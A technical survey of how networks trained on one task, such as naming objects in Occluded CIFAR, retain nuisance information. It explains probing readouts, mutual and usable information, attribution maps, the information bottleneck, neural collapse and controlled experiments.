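# Nuisance information retained in representations trained for a primary task

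## What it means for a network to keep information it does not need

A neural network trained on one task often carries information in its internal activations that the task does not require. A classifier that names the objects in photographs may still encode the brightness of the scene, the position of the object, or handwriting on the print. Properties that change the input but have no bearing on the answer are called nuisances. In *Visual Representations*, Soatto and Chiuso (2014) include viewpoint, partial occlusion and illumination among them.

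Leftover information can cause several problems. It can compromise privacy, since anyone who obtains the stored activations of a face-recognition system can try to recover a person's age from them, even if the system's makers only wanted identity. It can make a network fail on new data. Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, warn that flexible learning algorithms fit accidental correlations between nuisances and labels in the training set, and that these shortcuts fail when the correlations no longer hold. Nuisances can also distract an agent, a program that learns by acting and collecting reward. Some agents earn a bonus for reaching observations they could not predict, so a television that changes channel at random can ruin their exploration. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Drop-Bottleneck*, cite this "noisy-TV problem" as a motive for discarding irrelevant information.

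Engineers who reuse a trained network for a new task often want it to have kept information the original task did not need, since the new task may depend on that information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that such transfer requires only that the right information be present in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it.

### One picture, two tasks

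Each image in the Occluded CIFAR dataset is a photograph of one of ten kinds of object with a randomly chosen handwritten digit pasted over it, such as a ship with a 7. A network trained on these images learns to name the object, without any digit labels.

The network takes a picture, x. The part of the network up to some chosen layer is the *feature extractor*, f, and its activations at that layer are the *representation*, z = f(x). The rest is a classifier that turns z into ten scores, called *logits*, one per kind of object. A final step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The *primary task* is to name the object, which has label y, and the *nuisance task* is to name the digit, which has label n.

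Whether information is a nuisance depends on the task and the training data. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat finding its way through, but becomes relevant when the rat starts looking for a place to climb out. As for the data, if most ships in the training set carried a 7, the digit would be evidence that an object was a ship, and a network that relied on it would be using a real regularity in that dataset.

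Researchers use a two-phase test to find out whether the representation still holds the digit. First, they train the feature extractor and the primary classifier together, using only object labels. Then they freeze the extractor's weights and train a new classifier to predict the digit from z. Achille and Soatto ran this kind of test with a secondary network that received only the representation learned for the main task, and Kim and colleagues set out the two phases explicitly.

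A *readout* is any classifier trained on a frozen representation, and a *nuisance head* is a readout trained on the nuisance task. Many papers call a readout a "probe", the term that Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave to linear classifiers attached to a network's layers without affecting its training. The representation is frozen because, if mistakes on the digit could alter the extractor, the extractor would learn digits during the test, and a good score would not show what the primary training had left in the representation.

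A readout's score also needs a point of comparison. Guessing among ten equally common digits gives 10 percent accuracy, but that is a weak standard. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recommends setting both lower and upper bounds. One lower bound is the score of the same readout trained on a network with random weights, since even random features preserve much of the information in the input. A model trained directly on the raw input, without the frozen extractor, gives a rough upper bound.

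### Measuring what the representation holds

Accuracy depends on the readout, so theorists prefer a quantity that depends only on the representation. They start from *entropy*, which measures uncertainty:

H(n) = −Σ p(nᵢ) log₂ p(nᵢ)

For ten equally likely digits this comes to log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The conditional entropy H(n|z) is the average uncertainty about the digit that remains once z is known. The *mutual information* is the difference between the two, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define it:

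I(z; n) = H(n) − H(n|z)

Suppose z reveals only whether the digit is above 4. Five digits remain possible, which leaves 2.32 of the original 3.32 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between z and the digit is 1 bit. If z determines the digit, the mutual information is the full 3.32 bits. It is zero exactly when z and the digit are statistically independent. The network computes z from the picture x, so by the *data processing inequality*, z cannot contain more information about the digit than x does.

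Achille and Soatto (2017) use this measure in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* to define a nuisance as a variable n that affects x but satisfies I(y; n) = 0. They then give three properties of an ideal representation.

- It is *sufficient* for the label if I(z; y) = I(x; y), so that nothing the picture reveals about the object has gone missing.
- It is *minimal* if, among all sufficient representations, it has the smallest I(z; x), that is, it retains as little as possible about the picture as a whole.
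- It is *invariant* to the nuisance if I(z; n) = 0.

In the ship example, suppose the ten kinds of object are equally common and the picture always determines which one it shows. A sufficient representation must then hold 3.32 bits about the object, and a minimal one holds only 3.32 bits about the picture in total. A representation that also identifies the digit holds at least 6.64 bits. It is still sufficient, and the primary classifier can still be perfect, but it is neither minimal nor invariant to the digit. An extractor that gave the same output for every picture would be invariant to the digit, but its output could not be used to identify the object.

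All three definitions concern what information z contains, regardless of how it is encoded. Achille and Soatto note that any one-to-one re-encoding of z preserves these properties. Scrambling the activations could prevent any practical classifier from recovering n, but I(z; n) would not change as long as the scrambling was reversible in principle.

### Presence, readability and use

Because of that gap between content and format, the question "does the network keep the digit?" has to be split into three. *Presence* means that z contains information about the digit, so I(z; n) > 0. *Readability* means that a given kind of readout can extract that information. *Use* means that the network's own output depends on it.

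A toy example shows how a representation can contain information that the task output does not use. Let z consist of two numbers, s and d, where s is 1 for a ship and 0 for anything else, and d is the value of the pasted digit, from 0 to 9. The ship logit depends only on s. The two-class linear readout compares a weighted sum of s and d with a threshold.

| Property of the picture | Present in z | Readable by the linear readout | Used for the ship logit |
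| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship or something else | yes | yes | yes |
| Digit above 4 or not | yes | yes | no |
| Digit odd or even | yes | no | no |

In the last row, the value of d determines whether the digit is odd, so the full 1 bit is present. But a linear readout can only split the line from 0 to 9 at one point, and no single split classifies more than six of the ten digits correctly. A readout with a hidden layer could classify all ten. If the network were changed so that its later layers computed whether d is odd and lowered the ship logit when it is, the network would be using the property, but the linear readout would still fail on it. So a property must be present for the network to use it, but it need not be readable by the readout an experimenter happens to choose.

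Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn readability into a number. They fix a family V of permitted predictors and ask how much the best member of V gains from seeing z:

I_V(z → n) = H_V(n) − H_V(n|z)

The first term on the right is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V can reach without z, and the second is the lowest with z. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear (logistic) readouts, the toy representation has about 0.02 bits of usable information about whether the digit is odd, out of the 1 bit present. The paper's example is an intercepted, encrypted message that contains the enemy's plans but is useless to a reader without the computing power to decrypt it. Decryption greatly increases the usable information without increasing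 the mutual information, and a network's layers can do the same for information about a nuisance.

The distinction settles much of a dispute about which readout to use. Many researchers favour simple ones, on the grounds that a powerful classifier may learn the nuisance task by itself and so reveal little about the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take the other side and recommend the best-performing readout available. Their argument rests on a bound:

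I(z; n) ≥ H(n) − (cross-entropy of the readout)

The cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the readout gave to the correct digit. A nuisance head with a cross-entropy of 1.32 bits on fresh pictures is evidence that at least 2 bits about the digit are present. A better readout tightens this bound, while one with a cross-entropy of 3.32 bits lowers it to zero, which holds for every representation and so rules nothing out. Pimentel and colleagues are right if the question is whether the information is present, but an experimenter asking whether it is readable has to fix the kind of readout beforehand and report it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates whether information is present, whether a linear readout can decode it, and how complex a decoder has to be.

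No readout, strong or weak, can show that a network uses the information the readout recovers. Belinkov explains that the experimenter trains the readout in a separate step, and the network's own predictions do not affect the readout's score. A network may hold what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which later computation never uses. Showing use requires an intervention, as Pohl and colleagues argue for brains. This is comparatively easy in a network, where one can replace the 7 with a 2 and check whether the object logits change, or edit the activations directly and run the remaining layers.

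### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* is a picture that shows how much each part of an input contributes to a chosen output. For the ship photograph, it would be an image of the same size, bright at the pixels that mattered for an output such as the ship logit. Methods differ in how they define contribution.

The plain gradient map, from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, uses the derivative of one logit with respect to each pixel:

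Mᵢ = |∂S_c(x) / ∂xᵢ|

S_c is the logit of class c. Each pixel in a colour image has three values, and the map takes the largest of the three derivatives in magnitude. Near the given image, the network behaves roughly like a linear function whose weights are these derivatives. One backward pass computes the whole map. The logit is a better target than the probability because the probability of "ship" can also rise when the logits of other classes fall.

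However, a derivative measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − max(1 − x, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient map gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1.

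Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the chosen output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-variable example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores of all the pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. In practice, computing the integral takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

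The scores depend on the baseline. If the pasted 7 is in pure black ink and the baseline is a black image, then xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 on every stroke, and the strokes score zero whatever the network does with them. There is also no agreement that integrated gradients is the one correct way to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with a method borrowed from the theory of cost sharing, using the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the other method splits it evenly, and they call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective". They claimed that integrated gradients is unique within a narrower class of methods, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness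 claims, and they supply new sets of axioms that do single the method out.

Each of these maps is computed for one chosen output, which need not be the correct class. The same is true of Grad-CAM, a coarser method that works on a layer's activation channels instead of on pixels. After the two-phase test, the ship picture has twenty logits, ten for objects and ten for digits, and each has its own map. The ship logit's map helps show whether the network uses the digit. It can be dark over the 7 even when the representation z holds the digit in full, because the primary classifier may ignore that part of z. The map for the nuisance head's "7" logit is computed through the frozen extractor and a readout that the original network never contained. A bright 7 in that map helps show whether the digit can be read from z, but it would look the same if the original network made no use of the digit.

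## Theory: why training on one task does not remove the rest

A nuisance head can find the digit only if primary training left it in the representation, and the usual training objective contains nothing that would take it out. Most classifiers learn by reducing their cross-entropy, here measured on the object labels. This loss splits into three parts:

loss = H(y) − I(z; y) + mismatch

The dataset fixes H(y). The mismatch measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the best ones z allows, and is zero when they match. So training can lower the loss by putting more information about the object into z, or by fitting the classifier better to the information already there. Neither the digit n nor I(z; x), the total information about the picture, appears in the formula. In the ship example, a representation that holds only the 3.32 bits about the object can reach a loss of zero, and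 so can one that holds 6.64 bits about the object and digit together. Achille and Soatto likewise note in *Information Dropout* that cross-entropy enforces sufficiency, but not minimality or invariance.

The loss does not reward keeping the digit either, so what happens to it depends on the starting weights, the architecture, any added penalty or noise, and the path that training takes.

### The information bottleneck

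In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed an objective that does count surplus information, the *information bottleneck*:

minimise −I(z; y) + β I(z; x)

The term −I(z; y) falls as z gains information about the label, which is the part cross-entropy already covers. The term β I(z; x) is a charge of β for every bit that z holds about the picture, whether or not the bit is relevant. (Some papers attach β to the label term instead, so that a large β means little compression.)

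With the numbers from the ship example, the minimal representation scores −3.32 + 3.32β, the one that also holds the digit scores −3.32 + 6.64β, and one that is the same for every picture scores 0. At β = 0, including the digit does not change the score. For any β between 0 and 1, the minimal representation has the lowest score. Above 1, the constant representation has the lowest score, because the penalty for keeping information about the object exceeds its benefit.

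Discarding a nuisance need not hurt the primary task. Soatto and Chiuso give the example of averaging an image over all rotations about its centre, which leaves concentric circles. Nobody could reconstruct the original image from these circles, but they may still be enough to classify it. In practice, I(z; x) is hard to compute for a large network, so methods such as Information Dropout and Drop-Bottleneck approximate the penalty on it by adding noise to activations or dropping some of them.

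### A ceiling on nuisance information

Charging for all information about the picture may look like a blunt way to get rid of one digit. Achille and Soatto proved in their paper on invariance and disentanglement that it works for every nuisance at once. They assume that the nuisance carries no information about the label, that z is sufficient for the label, and that the nuisance affects z only through the picture. Then

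I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

The right-hand side is the surplus: what z holds about the picture beyond what the label requires. The proof takes four steps.

1. By the data processing inequality, I(z; y, n) ≤ I(z; x).
2. The joint information splits into I(z; y, n) = I(z; n) + I(z; y|n), where I(z; y|n) is what z adds about the label for someone who already knows the nuisance.
3. Since y and n are independent, knowing n alone leaves the uncertainty about y at H(y). Knowing n as well as z can only reduce the uncertainty that z leaves. Hence I(z; y|n) ≥ I(z; y).
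4. Sufficiency means I(z; y) = I(x; y). Substituting this into the earlier steps gives the bound.

For the representation that holds both object and digit, the bound is 6.64 − 3.32 = 3.32 bits, which is the entropy of the digit. The bound is an upper limit, so a surplus of zero guarantees that the representation holds no information about the digit. A surplus of 3.32 bits does not guarantee that it holds any, because all of those bits could be about the colour of the sea. Achille and Soatto show that some nuisance always accounts for the surplus, up to a remainder of at most H(y|x), but this nuisance may be an abstract mixture of everything in the picture other than the label.

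Ordinary training does not penalise I(z; x), so Achille and Soatto instead treat each weight as noisy and penalise the information that the weights hold about the training set. Under their modelling assumptions, reducing this information lowers the upper bound on the information the activations can hold about the picture. They also argue that *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard method of updating weights on small random batches of examples, already favours solutions whose weights tolerate a lot of noise.

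They tested the effect on handwritten digits with ten 4×4 squares scattered over each image. Here the digit is the primary label, and the pattern of squares is the nuisance. They trained a classifier at each of several penalty strengths and took its last convolutional layer before classification as z. To estimate I(z; n), they trained a second network, a discriminator, which received a pattern of squares and a representation and had to judge whether the two belonged together or the representation came from a random image. If D is the probability it gives to "random", a perfect discriminator satisfies

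log((1 − D)/D) = log(p(z|n)/p(z))

and the average of the right-hand side over matching pairs is I(z; n). As the penalty grew, the estimate fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant.

That is what the theory predicts, but the estimate is only as good as the discriminator, and Achille and Soatto say it comes with "no guarantees". The classifiers also had noise in the weights of all but their first and last layers. So the test supports the claim that a deliberate penalty can remove nuisance information, but it is much weaker evidence about networks trained without such a penalty.

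### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to solve by hand shows what can happen without a penalty. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is x₁, so x₂ is a nuisance. The representation consists of two linear hidden units:

z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂

z₂ = 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂

The output equals z₁, and training can change only the hidden weights. If a and b are the two weights of z₁, half the average squared error is ½[(a − 1)² + b²], whose derivatives are a − 1 and b. The derivatives for the weights of z₂ are zero because the output does not depend on z₂. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent moves the weights of z₁ a tenth of the remaining distance to (1, 0). They go from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.55, 0.27) after one step and to about (0.997, 0.002) after fifty. The weights of z₂ stay at (0.2, 0.4).

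At the end z₁ = x₁, and therefore

x₂ = (z₂ − 0.2z₁)/0.4

A linear readout recovers the nuisance without error, but the network does not use it. The derivative of the output with respect to x₂ is b = 0, so a gradient map of the output would be blank at x₂.

The representation already contained x₂ before the first training step, when x₂ = (0.5z₂ − 0.2z₁)/0.14 held. Training only removed x₂ from the one unit that the output reads. Using random batches would not change this, because the derivative of the loss with respect to z₂'s weights is zero on every example, so those weights stay the same whichever examples are drawn.

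*Weight decay*, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, does shrink the weights of z₂. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01 and the same step size, they shrink by 0.1 percent per step and take about 4,600 steps to become a hundred times smaller. The weights of z₁ settle at about (0.99, 0). Even then, x₂ remains exactly recoverable in principle, since a readout can multiply a tiny z₂ by a large number. If the activations are noisy, the readout magnifies the noise too and can no longer recover x₂ exactly. The table gives the information about x₂ in the pair (z₁, z₂), in bits, when each unit carries independent Gaussian noise.

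| Standard deviation of the noise | Before training | After training | After training, with the weights of z₂ a hundred times smaller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1.53 | 2.02 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |

Weight decay without noise removes nothing, and a little noise without weight decay leaves about 2 bits. Together they remove nearly everything.

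The example also shows a limit of the argument from noisy weights. The loss does not depend on the weights of z₂, so they could tolerate any amount of noise, and in a network that ran with that much noise, z₂ would carry no useful information. But this network's weights are exactly 0.2 and 0.4, so its representation retains information about x₂.

Fixing the output weights is a simplification, since in a real network they train as well, and most units receive some gradient. But a last layer of 512 units feeding ten logits still has at least 502 independent directions in which its activations can vary without changing any logit, so information along those directions does not affect the loss.

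### Does ordinary training compress anyway?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that training removes surplus information even when the objective doesn't explicitly require it. They trained small networks on a yes-or-no task with 4,096 possible inputs and tracked I(z; x) and I(z; y) for every layer. Both quantities rose during a short *fitting phase*, then I(z; x) fell during a much longer *compression phase* while I(z; y) stayed high. They attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent. Once the training error is small, the random differences between batches outweigh the average gradient, and the weights drift at random among solutions that fit the data. The layers ended up close to the bottleneck optimum. If this held in general, the bound above would imply that training removes most nuisance information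 by itself.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* and showed that it depends on the activation function, the function each unit applies to its summed input. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and +1. When Saxe and colleagues switched to ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers.

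Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to how the information was measured. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's activity into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. As the weights grow from small initial values during training, they first spread the activity over more bins, and the measured information rises. Later, most inputs push the tanh unit close to −1 or +1, so nearly all the activity lands in the two end bins and the measured information falls towards 1 bit. But the next layer receives the unbinned activities, so it can still use the difference between 0.991 and 0.998. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over the unit's input instead of its output, most of the tanh layers no longer showed compression.

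Random batches, the proposed cause of compression, were not necessary for it in tanh networks, which compressed about as much when trained on the full dataset at every step. Compression also did not track performance on new data. Some networks compressed but generalised poorly, while others generalised well without compressing.

In their last experiment, the one most relevant to nuisances, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on a target that depended on 30 of its inputs and ignored the other 70. Total information about the input showed no compression phase. But information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first grew and then fell, and it fell while the network was still learning from the relevant ones. So training can reduce nuisance information even while I(z; x) is rising, and someone who tracked only the total would miss it. To get finite numbers, Saxe and colleagues assumed noise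 of variance 1 in the hidden layer. At that noise level, training also lowers the two-unit network's information about x₂, from 0.14 to 0.11 bits. At a noise standard deviation of 0.1, however, the same weights and training raise it from 1.53 to 2.02 bits.

This sensitivity comes from applying mutual information to deterministic networks. If z is a continuous, noiseless function of x, it typically determines x to unlimited precision along at least one direction, so I(z; x) is infinite. On a finite dataset, I(z; x) is finite but uninformative. If all 4,096 inputs produce different activations at every layer, the value is log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits for every layer. Saxe and colleagues found this value for most layers when they measured at full machine precision. Any other value reflects bins or noise that the analyst added. The estimate can even differ between networks that compute the same function.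 Dividing one layer's weights by ten and multiplying the next layer's by ten leaves the output unchanged but shrinks the hidden activity relative to the assumed noise.

Information about a pasted digit cannot exceed 3.32 bits, but it reaches that maximum too easily. If different pictures always produce different activations, and the picture determines the digit, then z also determines the digit. I(z; n) is therefore the full 3.32 bits, however thoroughly the network has scrambled the picture. The bound does not help here because its right-hand side can be infinite.

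Later work did not settle whether compression occurs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks (2019)* defended the claim that it does, using estimators that adjust to the network's activity. *The learning phases in NN (2022)* cites a review that judged compression more likely to be absent, and a 2021 study that observed compression consistently only in the output layer. *To Compress or Not to Compress (2023)* describes the results for supervised networks as inconsistent. This is not very surprising, since so much depends on the bins and the noise.

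### Counting only what a reader can extract

Xu and colleagues' measure, usable information, avoids the problem because a digit that no permitted readout can decode adds nothing to the measure, even if z determines it. Restricting the family of readouts also makes estimation manageable. Xu and colleagues prove that, for families of limited complexity and with bounded losses, the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For linear predictors with squared error, usable information equals R² (the share of variance explained) multiplied by the total variance.

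Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* to revisit the compression question. Their readout was a small neural network, and their first task came from neuroscience. The input describes a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green. The network must choose the left or right target, whichever matches the board's dominant colour. The targets swap colours at random, so the dominant colour alone carries no information about the correct direction and is a nuisance in the strict sense, even though the network needs it to work out the answer.

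Networks that started from random weights ended with almost no usable information about colour in their last layer. But when Kleinman and colleagues first trained a network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) to report the colour and then switched to the direction task, a good deal of colour information remained. As in the two-unit network, the information that remained depended on what the starting weights encoded.

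They also trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to tell whether a CIFAR-10 photograph belonged to an even- or odd-numbered class. Usable information about the original ten classes rose early in training, then fell around epoch 100 until only the even-or-odd distinction was left. This looks like the compression that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby described, but it happened only with large learning rates and batches of 128 images or fewer. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network kept the finer information and still reached 95.8 percent validation accuracy, compared with 96.5 and 96.8 percent at two higher rates. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, usable information did not visibly rise and fall, though the final representation held little beyond what the task required. Similarly, *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs? (2019)* reports that head angle, age and sex became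 less decodable from the final layer as face recognition networks learned to identify people.

Architecture can also discard information, regardless of training. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct small patches of the input to each convolutional layer from that layer's output, one patch at a time. They studied nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In seven of them, R² was close to 1 at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, and only 0.1 to 0.4 at the last such layer. R² fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and was 0.79 at the last layer in EfficientNet-B0.

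The best predictor was how much each layer compressed its input, measured as the number of directions in which the input patches really vary divided by the number of output channels. Layers with more channels than such directions lost almost nothing, at any depth. Spiridonov and colleagues then compared trained layers with random layers of the same shape. The difference between the two varied across architectures, whereas trained layers should consistently preserve less if training generally erased information. Copying the trained weights' singular vectors (the layer's input and output directions) into a random layer tended to raise recoverability, while copying their singular values (how strongly the layer amplifies each direction) tended to lower it. These measurements are local, and high-variance directions dominate R², so a layer could score poorly and still transmit a small, distinct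 signal such as a digit.

### Neural collapse

The best case for erasure comes from the last layer before the logits. In 2020 Papyan and colleagues described *neural collapse*: when training continues after the training error has reached zero, the last-layer representations of all examples with the same label draw together towards a single point. The usual measure is

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks a generalised inverse. NC₁ measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and it approaches zero during training. The class means also move towards a symmetrical arrangement in which every pair is equally far apart. If the collapse were complete, z would be a function of the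 label alone and could retain no nuisance information.

Several theorists have proved that collapse occurs in a simplified model that treats each example's last-layer representation as a free variable. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, object that this model leaves out the input, so it cannot capture any effect the structure of the data may have on the representations. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The representations collapsed into five clusters, as expected, but each cluster contained two smaller ones corresponding to the original classes. These smaller clusters were still present after 1,000 epochs.

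To test how much of the original labelling survived, they split each of the five clusters in two with an unsupervised method, then trained a linear classifier on the representations using the resulting ten labels. It reached over 93 percent accuracy on the original ten-class test set, about what the same architecture achieves when trained on all ten labels. They also proved, for a network with one hidden layer and synthetic data, that gradient descent can keep different groups separable even when the groups share a label.

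A representation can be almost fully collapsed and still retain nuisance information, because NC₁ measures within-class variation relative to between-class variation. Suppose two classes have means at −1 and +1 on a line, and each class consists of two equal subgroups, one centred 0.01 below the class mean and the other 0.01 above it, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. NC₁ is then about 0.00005, which looks like near-total collapse. But a threshold at the class mean is ten standard deviations from the centre of each subgroup, so a readout can separate the subgroups almost perfectly.

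This makes the contrast with Kleinman and colleagues harder to interpret. Both teams trained a ResNet-18 on coarse CIFAR-10 labels with an initial learning rate of 0.1, but Kleinman and colleagues found no usable information about the finer classes, while Yang and colleagues recovered them almost completely. Kleinman and colleagues sorted the ten classes into two groups of five, and Yang and colleagues into five groups of two. Their readouts also differed. Kleinman and colleagues trained a small network on raw activations, which could miss variation that is tiny compared with the differences between groups, whereas Yang and colleagues searched for clusters inside one group at a time. Information about the finer classes may therefore have remained in the first network even though the readout could not use it.

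The distinction between airplanes and dogs is also not strictly a nuisance. A network more or less has to recognise airplanes and dogs to decide that a picture belongs to the airplane-or-dog group, so it learns the finer classes as a by-product of the primary task. A pasted digit does not help the network recognise the object, so retention of the finer classes is weaker evidence that the network would also retain the digit.

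## Controlled experiments that read out a known nuisance

Experimenters can avoid the ambiguity of airplanes and dogs by making the pictures themselves. If they choose each object's shape and colour independently, colour carries no information about shape, so any colour information in a shape classifier's representation is strictly a nuisance. The experimenters also know the true shape and colour of the object in every picture.

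### Shape, texture and colour

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, built two datasets of this kind. Each Trifeature image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. Each Navon image shows a large letter (the shape) made of small copies of another letter (the texture). They trained the standard image networks AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify a single feature, then froze the networks and trained linear readouts for every feature on several upper layers. They set aside three values of each feature for testing, so chance was one in seven on Trifeature and one in 23 on Navon.

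Much was readable before any training. These are the readout accuracies for networks with random weights:

| Feature | Chance | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | AlexNet, fully connected layers | ResNet-50, before final pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trifeature colour | 14.3% | 100% | lower | 100% |
| Navon shape and texture | 4.3% | above 60% | lower, still above chance | about 25% |

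Trifeature shape and texture were also readable above chance, shape more so than texture. Random weights mix the pixels, but a linear readout can undo much of the mixing.

Training raised the accuracy for the target feature wherever it was not already perfect, and the target became highly readable at every layer. Accuracy for the other features fell below the untrained level but stayed above chance. In AlexNet, these features were most readable at the last convolutional layer and less readable at each layer after it. Training therefore put some nuisance information, but far from all of it, out of reach of a linear readout. Part of the decline across the later layers may come from the architecture, because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed AlexNet's fully connected layers to 29 units for Trifeature and 95 for Navon. Width cannot explain the whole effect, since the untrained networks were equally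 narrow.

Relevance to the task did not fully determine which features stayed readable after training. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly readable from the trained AlexNet, while shape was less readable than before training at two of the three layers. When colour or texture only partly predicted a shape label, training suppressed it by about the same amount at most correlation strengths, and slightly enhanced it only when it matched the label in 90 percent of images. Training can therefore remove information that would have helped with the task while leaving information that could not. The features that came to dominate were those most readable from the untrained network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) adds that features learned early tend to dominate a representation, and that training on the harder feature first narrows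 the gap between the features without closing it.

A second set of experiments used strings of 32 binary digits instead of pictures. Each string had an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and a hard one, the exclusive-or of two digits (whether they differ), which requires a hidden layer. Readouts on the last hidden layer recovered the easy feature fairly well even when it did not predict the label, but they recovered the hard feature only when the network relied on it. Readouts with their own hidden layer did little better. A linear readout could still recover a single irrelevant input digit about 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. A complex nuisance can therefore be hard to recover even when the digits that determine it are fairly easy to recover. If a readout got each of two digits right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get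 their exclusive-or right only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

### Two digits side by side

Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, studied what happens when one person trains a network and another reuses it for a different task. Each image contains two digits side by side. They trained a network to name the left digit, froze all but the output layer, and retrained that layer to name the right digit. The new output layer is a linear nuisance head on the last hidden layer. The digits came from MNIST (handwritten digits) or SVHN (photographed house numbers), in all four combinations.

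A parameter β controls how closely the two labels are related. With probability β the right digit is the same as the left, and otherwise it is random. If all ten digits are equally common, the probability that both halves show a given digit is

β/10 + (1 − β)/100 = (1 + 9β)/100

Subtracting the 1/100 expected from independent digits leaves a covariance of 9β/100. The indicators "the left half shows this digit" and "the right half shows this digit" each have variance 9/100, so their correlation is β. At β = 0 the right digit is a strict nuisance, and a readout should reach only 10 percent accuracy if the representation holds no information about it.

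It scored higher than that with both architectures Mohamud and Brink tried, and accuracy rose steadily with β. One was a fully connected network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units, and the other had six convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers of the same two sizes. At low β, the right digit was easier to read from the convolutional network. Mohamud and Brink attribute this to its shared weights, since a convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a filter that responds to strokes in the left digit also responds to strokes in the right one.

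A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, so training could in principle set those for the right half to zero. But it starts them at random values, and little pushes them down. At the settings used, weight decay by itself would shrink a weight by less than 2 percent over the whole of training. To see whether the starting values were to blame, Mohamud and Brink trained fully connected networks whose weights for the right half started at exactly zero. These are the results at β = 0, in percent:

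| Left half | Right half | Left-digit accuracy, random start | Left-digit accuracy, zero start | Right-digit readout, zero start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | MNIST | 97.76 | 98.13 | 49 |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.85 | 97.99 | 20 |
| SVHN | MNIST | 77.74 | 79.43 | 69 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 78.89 | 79.99 | 19 |

The readout did about as well as it did on networks with a random start, so leftover starting weights cannot be the only source of the nuisance information. Mohamud and Brink explain that stochastic gradient descent moves the weights that started at zero slightly away from it. The derivative for a weight on a right-half pixel is the pixel's value times an error signal from the layers above. At β = 0 these products should roughly cancel over the whole dataset, but they do not cancel exactly in a batch of 256 images. The spare unit in the two-unit network could not drift this way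 because its derivative was zero on every example.

The two SVHN figures are weaker evidence than they look, because about 19 percent of the digits in SVHN are ones. A readout that always answered "1" would score about as well, unless the sampling made all ten digits equally common, as the correlation formula assumes. Always guessing the most common digit would not explain the 49 and 69 percent for handwritten digits.

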